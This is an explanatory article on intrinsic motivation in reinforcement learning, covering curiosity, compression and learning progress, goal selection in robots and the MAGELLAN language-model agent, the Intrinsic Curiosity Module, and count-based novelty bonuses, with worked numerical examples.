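# Curiosity, empowerment and intrinsic motivation as sources of general capability in artificial agents

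## Rewards that come from inside the agent

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation means training an agent (a program that acts in a game, a simulation or a robot's body) by rewarding it for learning, for meeting something unfamiliar or for gaining control over its surroundings. It is more common to reward an agent for completing a task that someone has set. The term comes from psychology, where it describes what people and animals do for its own sake. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) traces the computational idea back to 1976, when Douglas Lenat's program AM searched for mathematical concepts using rules about what counts as interesting. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described learning systems with a form of curiosity, and Richard Sutton proposed an "exploration bonus".

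Researchers use intrinsic rewards for two reasons. First, some tasks give rewards so rarely that an agent learning from them alone never starts to improve. Second, an agent that practises without a task might learn skills that are useful for many later tasks. A short calculation supports the first reason, but the second is a much broader claim and harder to test.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

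Both reasons belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard loop. At time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, such as the position of every piece on a board, and the agent picks an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1}, and the agent receives a number, the reward r_t, which rates what the agent did without showing what it should have done. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

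The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now adds 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, to the return when γ = 0.9, and about 0.82 when γ = 0.99.

Many methods also learn a value function, which predicts the return from each state or from each action in a state. Barto points out that a rise in predicted return then acts as a reward, so the agent can learn before a long sequence ends. In backgammon, for example, a good early move can be reinforced immediately. But the predictions must initially be learned from real rewards, so they can't guide an agent that has never received one.

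### Why rare rewards defeat trial and error

The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that this works tolerably well for problems with one decision at a time, such as choosing among slot machines, but fails badly on long sequences of decisions. The standard example is the "combination lock", in which one action at each step moves the agent forward, any other action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end of the sequence.

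Suppose the lock has 20 steps and four actions at each. A random agent opens it with probability (1/4)²⁰, so it needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. At a thousand attempts per second that takes about 35 years, and one more step would make it 140. If the environment gave a small reward for each correct choice, an agent that remembered its results would need at most four guesses per step, or 80 in all.

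Learning from failure does not help in the first case because the failures all look alike. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) works through a version of the lock for Q-learning, which stores a value estimate for each action in each state. If the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the agent happens to hit the whole correct sequence. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives the general rate for ε-greedy, which needs on the order of A^H samples when there are A actions and the goal is about H steps away.

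Designers often respond by adding intermediate rewards, which help when they lie along the right path. The same paper shows that when these rewards lead to the wrong corner, ε-greedy follows them, gets stuck and again needs exponentially many attempts to find the goal. Designers may also lack the knowledge needed to choose good intermediate rewards. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) gives navigation as an example. To reward each step towards a destination properly, the designer must compute the shortest path, which is the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

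The lock is a worst case, since most real tasks allow some mistakes and have more than one solution. But some problems that researchers care about are not far from it. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) compares a two-action version of the lock with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must cross rooms and collect keys before scoring, and finds that an untrained agent's returns have a similar distribution in both. An agent rewarded just for reaching an unfamiliar part of a room could start learning long before it collected its first key.

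### What makes a reward intrinsic

Psychologists came to the idea by finding behaviour that the rewards in their theories could not explain. In the 1940s Clark Hull held that all behaviour stems from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association, and that relieving a need is what reinforces an action. Barto collects evidence against this, including hungry rats that sometimes explored an unfamiliar space before eating and rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being offered food. His study was apparently the first to use the term "intrinsic motivation".

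Robert White argued in 1959 against simply adding curiosity and play to Hull's list of drives. A meal ends hunger, but exploration only tapers off, with no comparable event to end it. White grouped these behaviours under "competence", meaning effective interaction with the environment. Daniel Berlyne studied what attracts curiosity. He named novelty, surprise and complexity, and held that moderate amounts are more attractive than extreme ones. A 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise fits that view. They let rats run in a figure-eight track that had a more complex pattern on one loop than on the other. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later switched to the more complex one, and the reverse seldom happened.

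Barto shows that every reward signal arises inside the organism or machine, so where a signal originates can't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. A pat on the head becomes a reward signal only in the nervous system, and a robot's own circuitry has to turn sensor readings into a number. Curiosity, too, usually needs something outside the agent to be curious about. Novelty and surprise are distinctive because they depend on the agent's memory and beliefs, so the same event can surprise one agent and bore another.

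Barto sees a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. He bases this view on computer experiments by Singh and colleagues, who searched for the reward functions that worked best for simulated agents across many environments, as judged by a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. Agents rewarded for generally useful behaviour, including exploration and play, could score higher on this measure than agents rewarded only for meeting basic needs. On this account, eating and exploring both feel rewarding because both helped ancestors survive, though exploring helped less directly.

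Aubret and colleagues distinguish the two more strictly, treating an extrinsic reward as a fixed function that ignores the agent's previous experience. A coin in a game is worth 100 points on every visit, while a reward for unfamiliarity shrinks with each visit. In the preprint of the same survey, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) apply the rule to hunger, which counts as extrinsic even though it arises inside the body. For a reward to count as intrinsic, Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires only that the agent can compute it from what it observes in its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. That condition matters in practice, but it is too loose on its own, because a reward for bright pixels would meet it.

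An extrinsic reward is a reward signal that a designer ties to a particular task, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own predictions, knowledge or control, with no task specified. When an agent pursues an intrinsic reward persistently, the reward acts as a drive. Only the source of r_t changes, so the agent can use the same loop and learning algorithm as before.

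### A bonus or the only reward

Agents use intrinsic reward in two ways. The first adds it to the task's own reward as a bonus:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β sets the weight of the intrinsic bonus. If a game gives no extrinsic reward for the first thousand steps, the agent can learn only from the bonus during those steps. But if β is too large, the bonus can outweigh the task reward. For example, with β = 0.01 and an intrinsic reward of 0.5 at every step, a thousand steps of exploring add up to 5 points before discounting, so a task reward of 1 at the end will have little effect on what the agent learns.

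The second way drops r_ext and trains the agent on the intrinsic reward alone. Amin and colleagues class this under "reward-free exploration", a term that can mislead because the agent lacks only task rewards. The two uses share most of their techniques, and the survey lists several methods under both headings, but their criteria for success differ. A bonus succeeds if the agent scores better on the task at hand. An agent with no task reward has no such score, so its training succeeds only if what it learned proves useful for something else.

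### Three measures of information

Many intrinsic rewards come from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Three quantities recur.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits.

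Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Belikov gives the example of an agent in the middle of a grid that moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. Before the move, the next cell has an entropy of 2 bits. Once the action is known, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between the action and the next cell is 2 bits. If the agent instead faces a screen of random static that its buttons don't affect, the next picture has very high entropy, but the action carries no information about it, so the mutual information is zero. Rewarding the agent for unpredictable sights would therefore lead it to different places than rewarding it for control.

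The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x)·log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, then sees a light under it and becomes 90% confident that it is unlocked. The divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the agent had opened the door and become certain, the divergence would have been 1 bit. An observation that doesn't change the belief gives a divergence of zero. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping the old and new beliefs in the first case gives about 0.74 bits.

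### What general capability would mean

General capability is the ability to do well, with little further training, on many tasks that nobody specified in advance. It resembles White's concept of competence, which Barto restates for machines as a broad set of reusable skills. An agent that can already open doors and carry objects can combine those skills to solve a new problem, while a beginner would have to build a solution from individual movements. Barto therefore argues that researchers should judge such agents over whole collections of tasks.

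To test directly whether an intrinsic reward produces this ability better than task rewards do, researchers could give two agents of the same design the same amount of experience in the same environment. One would train on intrinsic reward alone, which is called reward-free pre-training, and the other would train on task rewards. Both would then get the same small amount of practice on a set of downstream tasks that neither had seen. Two more agents would help interpret the result. One would start the new tasks with no earlier training, to show whether the pre-training helped at all. The other would act at random during the first phase, to separate the effect of the intrinsic reward from that of exposure to the environment.

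The choice of rival agent and downstream tasks can decide the outcome of such a test. An agent that has trained on a thousand different task rewards is a far stronger rival than one that has trained on a single task. The downstream tasks matter as much. If they all involve reaching distant places, an agent that practised seeking out new places starts with an advantage. Barto expects the best reward function to depend on the tasks at which the agent should excel, and doubts that one principle covers all of intrinsic motivation. "General" capability therefore always means capability across some range of tasks, and an experiment can show it only for the range it tested.

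A designer cannot write rewards for tasks that nobody has thought of yet, but an intrinsic reward specifies no task, so an agent can train with it before those tasks exist. For the same reason, the reward does not direct practice towards what people will later want from the agent, and it provides no stopping point. Barto contrasts searching for a particular web site, which ends when the site is found, with searching for the best-tasting wine, which in principle continues until every wine has been tried. Reinforcement learning is the second kind of search.

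*Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes a typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan that divides intrinsic rewards into knowledge-based ones, which concern how well the agent can model its environment, and competence-based ones, which concern what it can do. Schmidhuber puts learning a good world model at the root of intrinsic motivation, but Barto holds that prediction is useful only as a means to control. A world model is the agent's learned predictor of what its actions will lead to.

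Three of the four main families of drive concern knowledge. Compression progress and learning progress reward the agent for getting better at describing, predicting or doing something. Prediction-error and novelty bonuses reward it for encountering things it failed to predict or has seldom seen. Information gain rewards observations that change the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The fourth family, empowerment and skill discovery, rewards the agent for being able to reliably affect the future in many distinct ways.

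## Compression progress and learning progress

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors. This works only if the predictor can improve wherever its errors are large, and random events cause errors that learning cannot remove. From 1991 he rewarded the predictor's improvement instead. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he restates the idea in terms of data compression, proposing that an agent should earn reward whenever it finds a shorter description of everything it has experienced so far.

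Compression is connected to understanding because any regularity in data makes it possible to store the data in fewer bits. In Schmidhuber's example, a record of falling apples takes up far fewer bits if it consists of Newton's law of gravity plus small corrections than if it lists every position separately. Einstein's general relativity then saved more bits by accounting for observations that deviated from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving.

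### Counting the saved bits

The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations and uses part of its computing time to compress it. Schmidhuber thinks storing everything is realistic even for a person. He estimates that half of the brain's capacity could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of a lifetime, comparable to the data rate of a film of reasonable resolution.

A compressed history has two parts. One is a model, which captures the regularities, and the other is whatever data the model leaves unexplained. The description length is the sum of the two:

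L(M, h) = bits(M) + bits(h | M)

Here M is the model and h is the history. When learning replaces an old model with a new one, the intrinsic reward is the number of bits saved:

r_int = L(M_old, h) − L(M_new, h)

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) traces this two-part count to the minimum description length principle in statistics. The count includes the model's own bits because otherwise memorising the history would count as compression. A model that contains a copy of a 1,000-bit history leaves no data unexplained, but it is also 1,000 bits long, so it saves nothing.

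Both models must also describe the same history. Suppose an agent describes 1,000 bits of experience in 400 bits, then gathers 500 more bits and improves its model. If the old model would need 700 bits to describe the longer history and the new model needs 600, the agent has made 100 bits of progress. Comparing the new model's 600 bits with the original 400 would wrongly give a loss of 200.

### Three streams of 1,000 bits

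Suppose an agent can watch three screens, each of which has shown it 1,000 bits. The first screen shows only zeros. The agent's compressor already has a rule for repetition, so the description is about 20 bits long and further study does not shorten it. The second shows the results of coin flips, which take 1,000 bits to describe however long the agent studies them. The third shows an unfamiliar pattern, whose description also starts at 1,000 bits.

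After some practice the compressor finds a rough rule for the pattern. The rule takes 50 bits to write down and its exceptions take another 350, for a total of 400. Later the compressor finds an exact rule that takes 60 bits and has no exceptions.

| Stream | At first | After one round of learning | After two rounds | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0, then 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, then 0 |
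| Learnable pattern | 1,000 | 400 | 60 | 600, then 340 |

Once the agent has learned the exact rule, it gets no more reward from the pattern, however long the pattern continues. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors would have stayed with the coin flips, and one rewarded for short descriptions would have stayed with the zeros.

The reward depends on the compressor as well as on the data. A very short program can compute all the decimal digits of π, but a program that only counts how often each digit follows another would find no pattern in them and make no progress. No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given string, so a real agent always compares two imperfect compressors and will treat some learnable patterns as noise.

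### The loop between compressor and controller

Schmidhuber's design runs two programs side by side. One of them, the controller, chooses an action at each time step based on the history and receives an observation. It then collects any curiosity reward that has arrived, or records a zero if none has, and updates its policy by reinforcement learning.

The compressor runs at its own pace and repeats five steps:

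1. It takes a copy of the history so far.
2. It measures how many bits the current model needs to describe that copy.
3. It runs a learning algorithm, such as the training procedure of a neural network, to look for a better model.
4. It measures how many bits the new model needs for the same copy.
5. It sends the difference to the controller as reward.

The measuring and learning can take many time steps. A robot might shake a rattle in the morning and receive the reward in the afternoon, when it is facing a wall. Its learning algorithm must work out that the reward came from shaking the rattle. Schmidhuber suggests marking the start of each evaluation in the controller's input, so that the algorithm has something to connect the reward to. The controller also has to anticipate that every source of reward will run out as the compressor improves. He notes that traditional reinforcement-learning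 algorithms are not guaranteed to handle this well.

He argues for building in this drive on the explicit assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve later tasks. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. He also says that curiosity rewards helped agents collect external reward faster in his group's earlier experiments. But the number of bits saved is a poor guide to usefulness. A robot that found a law for the paths of raindrops on a window might save many bits and never need the law again.

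### From saved bits to falling errors

Remeasuring an agent's whole history after every round of learning is expensive. Learning progress is easier to compute, because it tracks only how fast the agent's error or failure rate on some activity is falling. For a world model that predicts with probabilities, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the usual reward for a single observation s, which in bits is

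r = log₂ p_after(s) − log₂ p_before(s)

The model assigns the observation a probability of p_before(s) before learning from it and p_after(s) afterwards. If the probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the reward is 2 bits. The formula does not include the size of the model, which can matter. A large network could earn a reward by memorising one burst of static, because that would raise the static's probability. Compression progress would subtract the bits used to memorise it.

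Robots were an early use of the idea. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) starts from designs in which a robot seeks the situations where it expects the largest prediction errors. Such a robot might keep running fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The laws of mechanics determine the bounce, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall.

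Other designs rewarded a fall in the robot's recent average error, which solves the problem of the wall but fails when the robot can do several things. For example, a robot might have an error of 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it tracks moving ones. If it switches from gripping to tracking, its recent error falls by 0.6 although it has learned nothing. Practice at gripping might lower the error by only 0.05, so the reward would favor switching activities over practice.

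Oudeyer and his co-authors' own system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only across similar situations. It does this by dividing the robot's possible situations into regions and tracking the errors in each one, and it favours the region where errors are falling fastest. The researchers tested it on a physical robot placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate, and gave it no sequence of lessons. The robot first spent its time on situations that were easy to learn and then moved to harder ones, while avoiding those where it could learn nothing. The experiment shows that a measure of progress can order activities sensibly without a designer. It does not compare the robot's eventual skills with those of a robot trained on task rewards.

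### Robots that choose their own goals

Getting better at prediction can be an inefficient way to acquire skills. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) gives the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions. Each new movement gives the robot something to predict, but most movements have the same result. The number of possible movements also grows quickly with the number of joints, and Baranes and Oudeyer put the practical limit of their earlier prediction-based method at about nine or ten control dimensions.

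Their alternative is to let the robot choose its own goals, such as a position for its hand, which a lower-level learning algorithm then tries to reach. The robot compares its recent attempts at similar goals with older ones. If it is coming closer than before, it has made competence progress, and it will choose more goals of that kind. The robot makes no progress on goals beyond its arm's reach, so it gradually stops choosing them.

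Baranes and Oudeyer tested the method on an arm with more joints than it needed, a four-legged robot learning to walk in all directions, and an arm controlling a fishing rod with a flexible wire. Choosing goals by competence progress was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random. It also beat several standard methods in which a robot tries movements and observes the results. The robots set their own goals only in a limited sense, since the researchers had defined the space of possible goals.

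### Predicting progress in a language-model agent

An agent whose goals are expressed in language can have far more to choose from than one choosing positions for a robot arm. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studied how an agent could choose among such goals in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, giving about 20 million in total. Most are impossible because something they require is missing. For example, the agent can't grow a lion if the scene lacks the water needed for plants.

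For a goal g, the quantity of interest is how much k more episodes of practice would raise the agent's probability of success, P:

LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g)

The agent can't know its future success rate, so it uses the past change, P_t(g) − P_{t−k}(g), instead. Gaven and colleagues take the absolute value of this change, so the agent also practices goals it is forgetting. If success on some goal falls from 90% to 60%, the agent gives that goal the same priority as one whose success rate has risen by 30 points.

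Even this substitute is difficult to compute for thousands of goals. Testing each of 25,000 goals once after every 1,000 episodes would add 1.25 million test episodes to a training run of only 50,000. Keeping a separate record of the attempts at each goal requires no extra episodes, but most records stay nearly empty. Experts can instead group the goals, if they know which ones belong together.

MAGELLAN trains a language model to estimate the agent's probability of success at a given goal. It keeps older versions of this estimator, and the difference between the old and new estimates is the estimated progress. The model represents similar goals similarly, so an attempt at growing one plant also changes the estimate for growing another. The agent chooses some goals at random and practises the rest in proportion to their estimated progress. The random share falls from all goals at the start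 to a fifth at the end.

In the main experiment, Gaven and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals. They repeated the training with eight random seeds. Of the goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% raising herbivores and 0.1% raising carnivores. An agent that chose goals at random would have spent about 400,000 episodes on impossible goals and about 500 on raising carnivores.

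MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Agents that kept separate records never mastered the carnivore goals. An agent with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group that the agent could easily discard. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average. The error was 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 with separate records, which gave every new goal an estimate of zero. MAGELLAN's average error rose to 0.30 on unseen carnivore goals.

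In each episode, the environment still rewarded the agent for achieving a goal that the researchers had written. Learning progress only determined which goal the agent practised next. The experiment is therefore good evidence that progress estimates help an agent divide its time among known tasks, but weaker evidence that they produce abilities nobody specified. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from small models in a controlled world to open-ended learning in the real one.

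### Why progress is hard to measure

Noise in success rates can look like learning progress. Suppose an agent estimates its progress on a goal by comparing two batches of 20 attempts, while its true success rate stays at 50%. The measured rates will differ by about 0.13 on average by chance alone, and an agent that uses absolute progress would keep practising the goal. Goals that always fail or always succeed produce no such difference, so the agent favours half-mastered goals even when it has stopped learning. To distinguish a real rise from 50% to 55% from chance, it would need about 800 attempts in each batch, and its skills may change again before it finishes them.

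An agent also can't tell from past progress that a goal is just coming within reach. If it has never raised a carnivore, its success rate on that goal is zero, the same as on an impossible goal. In one test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals when the agent had mastered grasping and plants and was making no progress on anything. MAGELLAN then had no advantage over the simpler methods, and the agent with expert groups was quicker to find something new to learn. When they replaced the goals while the agent was already improving at carnivores, MAGELLAN recognised the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and did about as well as the agent with expert groups.

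Practice on one task can also improve performance on another. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining learning progress on a task regardless of which task the agent has been practising. Another hour of grasping might barely improve an agent's grasping but greatly improve its ability to grow plants, and a measure based only on the practised task would miss that benefit. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents that adapt to a task over several attempts. The usual measures track such an agent's immediate performance, so they miss improvement in its performance after adapting.

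For world models, the main difficulty is the computation needed to measure progress, which usually involves retraining the model repeatedly within each run. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether in-context learning could avoid this retraining. A model that learns in context uses earlier observations in its input to improve its predictions, without changing its weights. The standard reward requires the model to predict an observation again after learning from it, and the researchers show that the ordinary predictions of an in-context learner can't provide this second prediction in general.

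Elmoznino and colleagues propose hiding one observation from the model's input and measuring how much worse it predicts everything that follows. But this can reward observations from which the agent learns nothing about the world's rules. Seeing where a ball is now helps to predict where it will be next, even if the model already knows how balls move. The researchers prove that every reward built from a finite number of these predictions is biased in at least one environment. However, their reward becomes accurate over long runs when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments.

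### Does past progress predict future progress?

All of these measures rate an activity only after the agent has worked on it, yet the agent needs the rating to decide what to work on. Training a second model to predict progress could help, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that the progress to be predicted keeps changing, because an activity becomes boring as the agent learns, and that a single training example may require a full training run. They therefore ask what an agent could infer from its past progress alone, without knowing anything about the content of the task.

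Their analysis uses a string of bits, x, representing the agent's existing knowledge combined with something new. For each time limit r, K^r(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. With very little time, the best program just prints a stored copy, so it is about as long as x. A higher limit allows shorter programs that take longer to run. As r increases, K^r(x) therefore stays level or falls, and each drop is a breakthrough that more computation makes possible. For the learnable pattern on the agent's third screen, K^r(x) might start at 1,000 bits, drop to 400 and later to 60.

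To estimate the chance of another drop, Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure effort by the size of the models considered so far. Let k be the length of the best description found, m the size of the model that produced the last drop, and t the size that the search has now reached. Suppose also that all strings of the same length are equally likely. By a known counting result, about 2^(k−m) strings fit the observed history and have no further drop, while about 2^(k−t) strings fit it and do have one. The chance of another drop is then roughly

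2^(k−t) / 2^(k−m) = 2^(−(t−m))

The difference t − m is the stagnation length, or how far the search has gone since its last success. Each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance of another drop, and the expected number of bits still to be saved shrinks at the same rate. For a 1,000-bit string with k = 400, m = 50 and t = 150, the chance is about 2^(−100). The exponent also has an error term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, so the formula is of little use when the stagnation length is only a few bits.

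The formula also does not give a rate of decline per hour of work. Converting model size into running time requires the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time any program of a given length can run before halting. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly affect the result. An agent choosing between a task that saved 300 bits long ago and one that saved 50 bits recently should therefore prefer the recent one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with the methods of Baranes and Oudeyer and of MAGELLAN, which mainly measure the size of recent progress.

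Expected progress also depends on the kind of world the agent is in. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, most are nearly random, and a further drop saves only about 2 bits on average. If random programs generate the strings, regular strings are more common. In the example with k = 400 and t = 150, a further drop would then shorten the description to about 275 bits on average, a saving of 125. The chance of a drop is about 250 times higher than with equally likely strings, and the expected saving about 15,600 times higher, although both still fall exponentially with stagnation. Under a third assumption, which penalises strings that take long to compute, expected further progress is close to zero.

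Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked these trends by running every short program in three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. They stopped any program that had not finished within 100,000 steps.

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Rules repeatedly rewrite a string of letters | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | A row of cells updates according to each cell's neighbours | About 34 million |
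| Brainfuck | A minimal programming language, used here with seven instructions | About 2.3 billion |

When several programs produced the same output, the researchers could see how its shortest description got shorter as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less progress remained on average. The assumption that penalises long computations was less pessimistic in these experiments than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

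These tests involve no learning agent. They search exhaustively through tiny programs of at most 11 Brainfuck instructions. A neural network in training follows a single path and may miss improvements that an exhaustive search would find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider it reasonable to assume that a good learner stays close to the best possible curve, but they do not test this.

They also doubt that, outside such systems, the most recent breakthrough is the only useful evidence about further progress. Weather and living things seem to have regularities at many levels, so each discovery leads to new questions, and a long record of steady progress on them should be a better sign of further progress than one recent success. No one has yet worked out what assumption about the world would make such objects common, so the theory can't be used to determine how long an agent should keep studying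 them after its progress stalls.

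## Prediction-error and novelty bonuses

An agent can skip the measurement of progress and simply earn reward wherever its world model is wrong, as Schmidhuber's first curious agents did. The prediction-error bonus is the size of that error:

r_int = ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²

Here f is the world model, and the squared bars denote the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed numbers. The agent has to train f anyway, so computing the reward takes almost no extra computation. The error also tends to shrink in places the agent visits often, so the reward pushes the agent towards places it knows less well.

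The formula works badly when the state is a picture and the model must predict every pixel. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict where each leaf goes next, so it keeps earning reward for watching them even though they have no effect on it. A useful bonus would respond only to things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a car with another driver.

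### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues built such a filter, which they call the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). It has three neural networks and computes the bonus in four steps:

1. The encoder φ turns the picture s_t into a short list of numbers, φ(s_t), called features. In their experiments the list had 288 entries.
2. The inverse model g looks at the features before and after an action and predicts which action the agent took: â_t = g(φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1})). Training adjusts both g and the encoder to make this prediction more accurate.
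3. The forward model f predicts the next features from the current ones and the action: φ̂(s_{t+1}) = f(φ(s_t), a_t).
4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its bonus:

r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

The factor η scales the bonus. For example, if η = 1 and there are two features, predicted to be 0.2 and 0.9 but both actually 0.6, the bonus is (0.4² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.125.

The inverse model filters out details that don't help identify the agent's action. When an agent turns left, the walls shift to the right in its view, so their position helps identify the action. The position of a leaf doesn't help, so the encoder isn't trained to keep it. The inverse model also stops the encoder from reducing the forward model's error to zero by mapping every picture to the same features.

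But the filter removes more than Pathak and colleagues intended. An oncoming car matters to the agent, yet its position is of little use for inferring which action the agent just took, so the encoder may drop the car along with the leaves.

They tested ICM in a 3D maze from the game Doom, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the vest was about 270 steps away, an agent without a bonus never learned the task, while a curious one learned it quickly. At 350 steps, ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, and an agent that predicted pixels never succeeded. When the researchers covered 40% of the picture with static, ICM still reached a perfect score on the 270-step task, but the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved that task without static, struggled. No agent found the vest when the researchers replaced the bonus with random numbers, so the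 benefit depended on what the bonus measured.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on the ICM bonus alone crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward from the game. It got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and the agent always died there, so it had no evidence that the level continued.

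An obstacle of this kind can undo what an agent has learned. When Pathak and colleagues ran the agent from the first level on the third, it scored an average of 319 on a measure of distance covered. After further training there on curiosity alone, the average fell to 98. The agent could not get past a hard point and could already predict everything before it, so its reward dropped almost to zero and its policy slowly decayed, which the researchers compare to boredom.

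### Counting visits

Novelty bonuses depend on how often the agent has met a situation, so they need no prediction of what an action will do. With a small number of distinct states, the agent can keep a count N(s) for each and receive

r_int = β/√N(s)

The bonus on the Nth visit is β/√N, which gives β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth. The square root is used because the uncertainty of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. An algorithm that keeps such counts for each action in each state has a mathematical limit on how far it can fall short of the best policy.

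In a video game, however, the exact same picture seldom appears twice, so nearly every count is zero and every state looks equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solve this by estimating a count from a density model, which assigns each picture a probability based on all the pictures seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a picture before the model learns from it and ρ′ the probability straight afterwards. If the model behaved like a set of counts, with N̂ visits to this picture out of n̂ in total, one more visit would raise both numbers by one:

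ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ·(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a model assigns a picture a probability of 0.02. If training on the picture once more raises this to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If it raises it only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because a model that barely changes must already have been trained on many similar pictures. In their Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. This gives about 0.036 in the first case and 0.0036 in the second. A completely new picture would get a bonus of 0.5.

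They tested the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternately waited for 250,000 frames and walked upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, even though the model had seen many other images of the same road, and it then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. By the end, the chicken had reached the far side 1,285 times and visited its starting position about 140,000 times, and the starting position correctly had the higher pseudo-count. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, so they are more reliable for ranking situations by familiarity than for estimating the number of visits.

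Pseudo-counts also require the density model to meet certain conditions. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the original model with a more powerful neural network, gives two of them: training on an image must never lower the probability the model assigns to it, and the model must learn more slowly as training continues.

The change from ρ to ρ′ could serve directly as a reward, since log ρ′ − log ρ is the learning-progress formula applied to a density model. Bellemare and colleagues show that this difference is at most 1/N̂. After a hundred visits it is no more than 0.01, while 1/√N̂ is still 0.1. Kolter and Ng had already shown that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/N fade too soon to guarantee near-optimal exploration.

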